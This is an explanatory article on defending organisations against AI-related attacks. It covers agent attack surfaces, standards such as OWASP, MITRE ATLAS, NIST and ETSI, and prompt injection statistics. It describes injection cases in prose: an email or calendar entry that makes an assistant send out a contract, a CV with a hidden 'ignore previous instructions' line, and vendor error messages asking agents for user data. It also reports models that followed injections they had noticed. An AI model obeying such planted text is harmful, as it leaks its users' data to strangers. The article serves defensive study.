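# Model-aware cyber defence: monitoring for prompt injection, detecting manipulated models and analysing deepfakes

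## Why a deployed model is an attack surface

Model-aware cyber defence, a term with no standard definition, means protecting an organisation with security controls designed around the way AI models behave and fail. Some of the attacks it covers target a model. An outsider might hide instructions in a document so that a company's AI assistant carries them out, or tamper with a model before the company installs it. Other attacks use a model to deceive a person or an identity check, as when a criminal rings the accounts department using an AI-generated copy of the finance director's voice.

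A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence it or take something from it. For a web server, these include the login page, the network connections and any third-party code. Deploying a model, or putting it to work on real tasks, adds to the attack surface because anyone who can get text in front of the model has some influence over what it does next. For an assistant that reads email, that means anyone with an email account. The European standards body ETSI wrote separate rules for AI partly for this reason. The introduction to its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists hidden instructions and data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data, among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software.

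### Models, prompts, agents and tools

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. It chooses each fragment using probabilities that it computes from all the text before it. Those probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Further training makes it follow instructions. Because the model's behaviour comes from these numbers rather than from rules written by a programmer, a security reviewer cannot read the code to find out what the model will do with a particular email. The same input can also produce different outputs on different occasions. An investigator who has only the model's answer has little evidence, according to *Input threats*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer community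 that publishes security advice for software developers. The investigator also needs the input, the model version and the settings.

A prompt is the text that someone gives a model to direct its response. Most commercial applications combine at least two prompts. The developer writes a system prompt, which sets the model's role and rules and stays in place across conversations, and the user types a request.

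An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is any program that the model's output can trigger, such as a mailbox search, web browser, calendar or payment system. The model produces only text, and the software around it detects tool requests in that text, runs the tools and adds the results to the model's next input.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop. For example, an employee might ask an assistant that manages an office mailbox to find a supplier's latest invoice and forward it to accounts. The agent starts with the system prompt and the employee's request. Some agents then fetch background material from a store of documents (retrieval-augmented generation), and some write out a plan before acting. Next, the model produces a tool call, which consists of the tool's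 name and the details it needs, here a mailbox search and the supplier's name. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the matching emails, as tool output, to the text the model is working from. The loop then starts again, this time perhaps with a call to the forwarding tool.

Some of the text in that loop is less trustworthy than the rest. Wang and colleagues treat the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted, and tool output as untrusted because it comes from an environment the agent does not fully control. They give training data and retrieved documents an intermediate label, since most researchers assume this material is clean and a few study what happens when it is not. A conventional program can take in such inputs through separate channels, but an agent receives them all in one continuous text. The markers between them do not reliably keep them apart, so a stranger's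 email sits alongside the employer's instructions.

### Controls and their errors

A security control is a measure that prevents an attack, detects it, or limits and repairs its damage. A lock is a preventive control, and so is a rule that the mailbox assistant may draft replies but not send them. A burglar alarm is a detective control because it alerts someone to a break-in without blocking it. Restoring files from a backup is a corrective control.

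OWASP's guide has AI versions of all of these. Capping how many requests each user can send is a preventive control, because many attacks on models depend on trial and error, and the cap makes each trial slower and more expensive. Detective controls include recording inputs, outputs and model versions, and searching the records for odd patterns. Corrective controls include rolling a model back to an earlier version known to be sound, and cutting off an agent's access to its tools while staff investigate. Much of this is established security practice applied to AI. OWASP compared its monitoring advice with the logging and monitoring controls in ISO 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, and judged that those controls already cover it. However, they give no detail on what an attack on a model looks like.

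One argument holds that prevention alone will never be enough to secure AI. In June, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. An operator who accepts this cannot secure a model once and then leave it alone. But a proof of this kind does not give the failure rate of any particular defence, which must be measured.

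Much of the measurement concerns detectors, which are programs that score an input as malicious or benign, or as synthetic or authentic. Suppose a detector scans 10,000 harmless incoming emails and 100 that contain an attacker's instructions. It gives each email a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold that the security team chooses. The figures below are invented.

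| Threshold | Attacks flagged, of 100 | True-positive rate | Harmless emails flagged, of 10,000 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 90% | 200 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 70% | 20 | 0.2% |

The true-positive rate is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses only 10 attacks, but 200 of its 290 alarms are false. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but increases the number of missed attacks from 10 to 30. The detector's underlying ability to tell attacks from harmless inputs is the same at both thresholds.

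The better setting depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person checks each flagged email, 200 false alarms may be tolerable, but if flagged emails are deleted automatically, the company loses 200 genuine messages. OWASP notes that automatic blocking can eliminate the harm from a detected attack but disrupts legitimate work when it is too aggressive, so it advises reviewing thresholds periodically. The choice also depends on how rare attacks are. With 10 malicious emails in the pile instead of 100, the lower threshold would produce about 9 correct alarms and the same 200 false ones, even though both rates in the table would be unchanged.

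### Three places to attack

Attacks that involve AI can exploit the ordinary software around a model, the model's behaviour, or the people and identity checks that a model's output can deceive.

The ordinary software includes the servers, databases, access keys and third-party code that any online service needs, along with the files that hold the model's weights. A flaw here would be a flaw even if the server did not run a model. An attack on behaviour leaves this software intact and running as intended. The attacker gets the wrong result out of the model by choosing what goes into it, either during training or in use. In an attack on people or identity checks, the attacker usually owns the model, and the victim may not own one.

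Some hypothetical cases show how well this division holds up. In the first, a company runs a model on its own server, and the program that answers requests has a bug. A malformed request makes the program send back parts of the server's memory, including other users' conversations and some access keys. The bug has nothing to do with the model. The company fixes it, replaces the keys and tells the affected users, as it would have done twenty years ago. A vulnerability scanner that wasn't designed for AI systems could have found the bug.

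So far the case is purely conventional, but its consequences may not be. If the attacker also gets away with the weights, they can study the model at leisure on their own machines. OWASP warns that many attacks through a model's inputs become far easier for someone with access to its internals, and 9 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed assume access of that kind. An old-fashioned leak can thus equip an attacker to go after the model's behaviour. (This matters much less if the company was running a freely downloadable model, since the attacker could have had a copy anyway.)

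An outsider can attack the mailbox assistant by sending the employee an email that tells the assistant to find the latest contract and send it to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the assistant processes this email with the rest and sends out the contract. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the outsider steals no password and exploits no software bug, so there is nothing to patch. When OWASP (2025) launched its list of risks for agents, it linked the first entry, agent goal hijack, to incidents in which hidden prompts had made workplace assistants silently leak data.

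The entry point in this case is the model's behaviour, but the amount of damage depended on the assistant's permission to send email to strangers. Without that permission, the attacker would have achieved a misleading summary at most. The most dependable remedy may therefore be a restriction in the ordinary software, even though the weakness is in the model. ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

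In the last case, a clerk takes a phone call from someone who sounds exactly like the finance director and wants an urgent transfer. The caller exploits the clerk's habit of recognising colleagues by voice, so the defence has to start with that habit. The clerk's employer may not use AI at all, and its computers are working normally, so a scanner for software flaws or planted instructions would have nothing to detect.

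Banks that verify customers by voice automatically often use a machine-learning model to do so. A cloned voice played to such a system is an input made to push the model into a wrong decision, which OWASP would classify as evasion, one of its categories of attack on a deployed AI system. The same recording could also be used to deceive a human clerk.

An incident can therefore cross these boundaries, but the division is still useful if a security team uses it to ask where the attacker got in and, separately, where a control could have stopped the harm. The two answers are the same for the leaking server but differ for the mailbox assistant. In the second case, a team that looked only at the point of entry would spend its whole budget on making the model harder to fool.

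### How models joined the list of things to defend

Security teams work from lists of what their organisation owns, what weaknesses are known and what attackers do. AI models have appeared on those lists mostly since 2023, through documents with rather different purposes.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning supplies the vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest final edition, appeared in March 2025. NIST released a new draft under the same title (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026) on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of the model's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. One co-author works at the UK's AI Security Institute and another at ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices. According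 to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST now writes "SI", for Super Intelligence, where its earlier editions had "AI". A taxonomy is modestly useful in practice because two teams that both write "poisoning" in an incident report ought to mean the same thing by it.

ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of what attackers do. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks, which many security teams already use. Its tactics are an attacker's aims at each step, such as gaining access or stealing data, and its techniques are the ways of achieving them. It also includes countermeasures and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, counts 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies in version 5.1.0 of November 2025, up from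 15 tactics and 66 techniques a month earlier. It also mentions version 5.4.0 of February 2026. EC-Council, which sells security training, has since reported 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, in which case the comparable figure for version 5.1.0 is 140.

The exact version matters less than it would for a standard, because MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project begun in 2024 helped to add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 case studies and more than 10 countermeasures, with a particular focus on agents and language models. They also describe a new filter that separates mature threats from emerging ones. This makes ATLAS a better guide to spending, because a laboratory demonstration should not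 carry the same weight as an attack that criminals use every week.

MITRE (2026) describes how its staff used the catalogue to investigate OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. They matched observed patterns to ATLAS entries, mapped the attack as a sequence of steps, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking a chokepoint should be a better use of a defender's effort than working through the list in order. The distinction between AI attacks and other attacks is also becoming less clear. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record that version 20 of its general catalogue, ATT&CK, released on 13 October, added techniques that target or use AI, as well as a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure.

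The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the most serious risks to software built on large language models (LLMs). OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August. SC Media reports that prompt injection keeps first place, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (being able to do more than the job requires, as the mailbox assistant could). Supply chain risks come fourth and data or model poisoning fifth. The lower half consists of unbounded consumption (running up computing costs or exhausting capacity), misinformation, the exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many applications store and search text), and careless handling of a model's output. The list includes both weaknesses in model behaviour and conventional ones, such as passing a model's output to another program without checking it. It does not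 cover deepfakes such as the cloned voice on the telephone.

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, contributors tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents, according to OWASP (2026). Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that secures agents, said that expert judgement and the incident data matched most clearly on excessive agency. Testing against incidents is an improvement, but the records contain only what somebody noticed and reported, so a silent data leak is less likely to appear in them than a chatbot's public failure. F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo, which all sell security products, joined as sponsors when OWASP announced these results. Their sponsorship doesn't justify rejecting the ranking, but it makes seeing the underlying incident data more important.

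OWASP published a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026, in December 2025. It credits the list to more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. Alongside the new ranking for language models, OWASP also took over the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification, to extend its guidance towards rules that software enforces while an agent is running.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, is for managers who already organise their security around NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and want to know where AI fits. It has three areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks carried out with AI. The first covers both the leaking server and the hijacked assistant, and the third covers the cloned voice. The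 Profile has the broadest scope of these documents but is also the least finished. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held a workshop that month to inform the next draft, where participants raised AI attack surfaces and the stability of the Profile over time.

All of these documents are advisory in tone, whereas ETSI's is a set of requirements. It first appeared in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles and, according to SecurityBrief UK's *ETSI sets global baseline for AI cyber security with new standard* (2025), 72 trackable requirements. Its successor, EN 304 223, is a full European Standard. ETSI adopted version 2.1.1 on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the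 text is based on guidelines by the British and American cyber security agencies and on a UK government code of practice.

The 13 principles cover a system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and disposal. ETSI assigns most duties to the developer who creates or adapts the model, the operator who runs it, and the custodian who controls the data. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers, operators and data custodians shall keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including the connections between them. Developers shall security-test every model they release, operators shall test again before deployment, and both should use independent testers. Operators shall log what the system and its users do, but analysing those logs for signs of attack is only a recommendation, so an organisation could conform without doing it.

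ETSI says that developers will probably discover poisoned training data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where public data came from and recommends that they record the address and the date, so that they can later check whether a reported attack affects them. It also warns readers that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after they apply controls. The standard offers little against cloned voices beyond staff awareness of AI-related threats, which is reasonable because it is meant for people who build and run AI systems.

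The agreement among these documents is not independent confirmation. ETSI cites ATLAS, OWASP and the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, and OWASP links its list to ATLAS and NIST's publications. Marissa Dotter, co-author of the report on ATLAS, is also an author of the Cyber AI Profile. The documents share a vocabulary because a fairly small community wrote them while reading one another's drafts. The shared vocabulary is convenient for users, but because the documents have common origins, a gap in one may well appear in all of them.

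### How many organisations inventory, test or log their models

An obvious way to survey organisations against ETSI's requirements is to ask whether they have a list of the models they run, whether anyone tested those models for security before use, and whether they keep a record of what the models do. The public evidence on adoption mostly covers other topics.

Interest is high. OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 list within 48 hours and over 30,000 project members on LinkedIn. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to ATLAS, among them five banks (Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered), a hospital group and several security vendors. Large, heavily regulated firms evidently think the subject is worth their employees' time. But downloading a list doesn't mean a firm has put controls in place, and firms that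 volunteer to improve a threat catalogue are probably well ahead of the rest.

Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), part of the consultancy's April 2026 technology review, rates the ATLAS catalogue "Assess", which means worth exploring and ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt". Its consultants find that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) cites security experts who believe many organisations already use agents that their IT and security teams don't know about. If they are right, these organisations' inventories are incomplete, and the teams cannot test or log the missing agents.

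Both are plausible impressions from people who see many companies from the inside, but neither comes from a survey, and "many" and "often" can't be converted into percentages. A usable figure would require a survey that samples organisations in general, rather than a vendor's customers or a conference audience, and asks about specific acts, such as whether the company has a written inventory of models and when someone last updated it. The survey would also have to account for security managers who report having no agents because they don't know about the ones their company has.

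## What prompt injection is and whether it can be fixed

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a language model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the people it is working for. The term dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a shop's system prompt might forbid its chatbot to give discounts, and a customer might type a message that gets one anyway. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else, as with the email that made the mailbox assistant send out a contract.

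Indirect injection is the bigger worry for most organisations. The attacker needs no account on the system, and the victim only has to use the assistant normally. It is also cheap to repeat. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and, if the attack works, compromise every agent that summarises it. (A system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes when it releases the model.)

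Jailbreaking is a related attack in which a user persuades a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse no matter who asks, such as explaining how to build a weapon. Prompt injection instead gets around the instructions for one particular job. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop a stranger from injecting a request to forward the latest contract, because that request would be proper if it came from the employee. Attackers also combine the two methods. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found jailbreak-style wording in 43% of the injections it collected from the web.

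A model that resists prompt injection well can still be poor at refusing malicious requests. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), but it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models compared.

### A CV with hidden text

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses the example of a recruitment system in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The recruiter's software builds a prompt from an instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the text of the CV. One candidate adds a hidden sentence, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

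A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV, but the software extracts the text without its colours, so the model receives the hidden sentence along with the candidate's education and work history. The model now has one instruction from the recruiter and another from the candidate in the same run of text. If it follows the candidate's, an unsuitable applicant gets an interview.

The harm is small here because a person still conducts the interview. The same trick would matter more if the system could also send job offers or open other candidates' files. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections on the web that promoted job candidates.

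The CV attack closely resembles SQL injection, which web developers have dealt with for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname, and its program pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change what the command does, and might obtain the whole customer table. As with the CV, the system treats data as an instruction.

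Developers can fix this completely with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap for the surname, and supplies the surname separately. The database parses the command before filling the gap, so it treats whatever goes there as a surname, even if it contains SQL. The program does not have to recognise an attack or keep a list of suspicious phrases.

David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages experienced developers to expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had protected themselves. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks to produce better defaults. He fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their applications, with no equivalent of parameterised queries to stop it.

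### The NCSC's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. A language model predicts the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and does nothing else.
2. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV are both simply tokens in that text. The model therefore enforces no boundary between instructions and data.
3. A parameterised query works because a database does enforce such a boundary. Without one, developers cannot build an equivalent for a language model.
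4. Developers can make prompt injection less likely and limit the damage, but they will probably never eliminate it.

The inference from step 1 to step 2 is the easiest to dispute. A program that predicts tokens can still learn to treat a CV differently from a recruiter's instruction. If its training contains enough examples of an assistant ignoring orders in documents, the most likely continuation after such an order will ignore it. Developers train models this way and also mark which parts of a prompt are data. David C mentions both methods and describes them as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

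His argument still holds despite this objection if "enforces" means "guarantees". A trained model only tends to keep instructions and data apart, and its developer can measure that tendency only on the inputs tested. A parameterised query keeps them apart for every possible input.

Agents pose a further difficulty that databases do not, because they are sometimes supposed to follow instructions found in data. An employee may, for example, tell the mailbox assistant to do whatever a supplier's email asks. Whether the assistant should obey a particular sentence in that email then depends on what the employee intended. Even a system that could perfectly enforce a boundary between instructions and data would need someone to specify where that boundary was.

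The argument concerns only current language models, so it does not rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart throughout. It also does not apply to the software around a model, which can block a tool call by a fixed rule whatever the model produces. David C says only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a complete fix. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to say otherwise, also acknowledged in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

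He proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. For example, an office print server might have permission to write to any folder. An employee without access to the payroll folder asks the server to save a file there, and it overwrites the payroll. The programmer can fix the server by making it check the employee's permissions before it acts.

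This repair works because the server can establish whose request it is carrying out. A language model that has processed a recruiter's instruction and a candidate's CV cannot reliably tell whose request it is carrying out, so David C calls it inherently confusable. He therefore advises developers to assess an injection by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have only the powers one would give a stranger. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

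### How far training has reduced the risk

Newer models are much harder to hijack, which is the best reason to doubt the NCSC's pessimism. If training can make the attack success rate low enough, many organisations will not care that nobody can prove it is zero.

Anthropic now measures this with a test that the security firm Gray Swan developed with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Gray Swan held public competitions in which people planted instructions meant to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or move money. It kept the attacks that worked on several models and now replays them against new models.

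The system card for Claude Opus 5 used a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates were 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. The comparison comes from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and the rival models ran on their public services, with whatever safeguards those included.

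By September, Gray Swan had enlarged the test to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic reports 0.1% and 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result from another developer, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

On this larger test, however, Opus 5's rates rose from 0.2% to 0.4% and from 2.0% to 4.8%. The new attacks were probably harder, but Anthropic had also changed the set-up by leaving on its filters against misuse, which pass some requests to an older model. A rate like 0.2% applies to one collection of attacks, and a different collection can double it.

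### Why the one-attempt figure is not enough

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Opus 5 on the original test, *p* is 0.002 and *k* is 15, so the predicted figure is about 3.0%. The reported figure was 2.0%. Other results are also lower than predicted, including those for an older model in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

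| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, 37 scenarios | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, 37 scenarios | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28 scenarios | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

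Rounding explains the discrepancy in the top row. Fable 5.1's 0.1% is rounded from 0.07% (five successes in 7,124 runs), and with the more exact figure the formula predicts the reported 1.0%. But rounding cannot explain the difference between 99% and 63%.

Most of the remaining gap arises because successes cluster in a few scenarios. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on computer use, in which the model operates a graphical screen as a person would. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts worked. All the successes came from a single scenario. If attempts were independent, about 66% of the scenarios should have had at least one success. An attacker who has already failed many times is probably facing one of the hard scenarios and can expect to keep failing.

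Dependence between attempts can also raise the success rate above the formula's prediction, because a real attacker can learn from each failure and change the next attempt. A test that replays a fixed set of attacks does not measure this effect.

A security team therefore cannot calculate the risk from many attempts using the figure for one, and should ask the developer for measurements at 10, 100 or more. The one-attempt figure is still useful for a different calculation. If an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, an attacker who tries it on 1,000 assistants will hijack one on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. (Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked elsewhere, so an ordinary attacker's first effort should do worse.)

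### Results by setting and by attacker

A single score for a whole model can also hide large differences between tasks. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 card, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in Anthropic's later cards, so they are probably the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

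The coding result alone would have misled a company into thinking the problem was solved. By September, Fable 5.1 had cut the attack success rate in computer use to 2 in 2,800 attempts. The tests may differ in their details, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

In coding tasks, by contrast, attacks succeeded unexpectedly often. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves by practising against models. In the Opus 5 card, 0.56% of Shade's attempts against that model succeeded in coding tasks. The September card gives 2.68% for the same model and the same 40 scenarios. It also introduces a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5 and broke all 40 scenarios at least once. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and broke 38 scenarios.

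Anthropic is right to call this a highly permissive test. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system, and repeated failures might alert somebody.

Anthropic's filters against misuse in cybersecurity sent about 64% of the requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. This is encouraging, but those requests were not a random sample, because the filters had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking. Customers get the older model as part of the product, so the filters left the product more open to prompt injection. Scanning tool output for injected instructions cut the success rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded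 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

Both sides are therefore partly right. Training has made models far more resistant to known attacks, and an organisation choosing between models should take the difference between a 1% and a 20% failure rate seriously. But Opus 5's failure rate in the September coding tests rose from under 3% to over 90% when only the attacker changed. No comparable failure has been reported for parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection. An organisation can expect fewer incidents with a low-scoring model, but the score does not justify giving an assistant powers that would be disastrous if a stranger took control of it.

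### How common injections are on the web

The attacks in these tests come from competitions and automated attackers. To find attacks already on the public web, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) for 3,963 telltale phrases. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet.

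Most such phrase searches find articles about prompt injection as well as actual injections, so two reviewers checked the matches, partly in groups of similar cases. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as injections. Of these, 12,075 came from Common Crawl, where they appeared on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about 8 pages in every million and one host in roughly 87,000.

These are minimum figures. The search was limited to known English phrases, so it would miss injections in other languages, disguised wording and sites that show the instructions only to AI agents. It also couldn't cover private mailboxes or shared company documents, where an injection might do the most damage.

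54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common was a request for random numbers. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors because they were in parts of the page that browsers do not display or were concealed, for example with tiny or low-contrast text. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

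The researchers sorted the injections by apparent purpose. One injection can have more than one purpose, so the rows overlap.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
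| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Theft, the purpose that most worries security teams, accounts for 13 cases. That count is a poor measure of how often criminals attempt it, because a careful thief has no reason to leave the instructions on a public page where an archive could collect them.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked. They took 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. The overall rate for closed-source models was 0.6%.

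Plain text was the riskiest format across all the models, with a rate of 3.9% against 1.1% for HTML, the code behind a web page. The code contains clues that an instruction is hidden or lies outside the main content, and extracting the text removes those clues, as it did with the white letters in the CV. But full HTML was often too long for the models, and about a fifth of those trials ended in errors, which are not evidence that a model resisted the injection.

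In six trials, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. A warning in a model's answer therefore does not prove that the attack failed. None of these trials involved an agent with tools, so they show how often models obey injected text but not how much harm would result.

Malicious injections on the web appear to be increasing. Khodayari and colleagues report that Google, which also searched Common Crawl, found a 32% increase between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Palo Alto Networks has described disguised injections in its own internet data. Neither company estimated how common injections are on the web as a whole, so the 32% increase is from an unstated and probably small base.

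### Websites that instruct AI visitors for their own protection

Many of these injections come from website owners. In Common Crawl, 81% were part of the site's own content, and only 2% were in comments or other user contributions. Some owners tell AI systems not to train on their text or reuse people's biographies. Others ask any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word, which reveals applicants who are using AI.

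It seems harsh to call this an attack. Website owners have long been able to state their wishes to automated visitors in a file called robots.txt, but some agents ignore it. An owner who then writes the request where a language model will process it is arguably just using a more effective way to make it.

But the owner's motive is a poor basis for a definition, because the agent is working for someone else and cannot verify why a page contains an instruction. It is also hard to separate offensive injections from defensive ones. The researchers class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, yet the host counts in the table imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts had injections of both kinds. An owner tired of automated copying might well ask for random numbers and forbid reuse of the content in the same sentence.

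A more workable approach is to count as an injection any text meant to redirect an agent working for someone else, and then to judge its seriousness by the request it contains. A user whose agent finds a notice forbidding copying learns the owner's terms and can decide how to respond. A request for the user's private information is more serious, even from a legitimate business.

Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider, made such a request this week. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer was using an AI agent to run ordinary queries through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, calls to the company's computing, database, billing and identity services began to fail. Some of the error responses contained instructions for the agent to send back information unrelated to the queries: the computer's login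 name, the developer's email address, the public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions and tools.

The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and confirmed that the responses came from Alibaba Cloud's own domain. Another forum user could not reproduce the responses. On 2 December the company acknowledged the practice and said that a high rate of requests had triggered a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It promised to stop returning such messages as prompts. The request rate does not explain every case, because the developer also received the prompt after a single request that carried the tool's identifier.

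The incident is known only to have interrupted the developer's work. He supplied none of the requested information, and The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had done so, though Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. Under the definition above, this was still an indirect prompt injection, and a fairly serious one given what was requested. It came from a supplier the developer had chosen, through that supplier's official tool and over a connection with a valid security certificate. The certificate identified the sender but could not show whether an agent should obey the response.

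## How detectors of injected text work

Besides checking who sent a message, defenders can check what it contains, usually by running each tool output through a detector before the agent reads it.

Suppose an outsider sends an employee a meeting invitation, which her calendar accepts automatically. The description contains an agenda followed by an instruction for any AI assistant to email the latest contract to an outside address. When she asks her assistant where tomorrow's meetings are, it calls the calendar tool, which returns all of that day's entries as one block of text, including the planted instruction. Before passing this block to the model, the surrounding software sends it to the detector and waits for a score.

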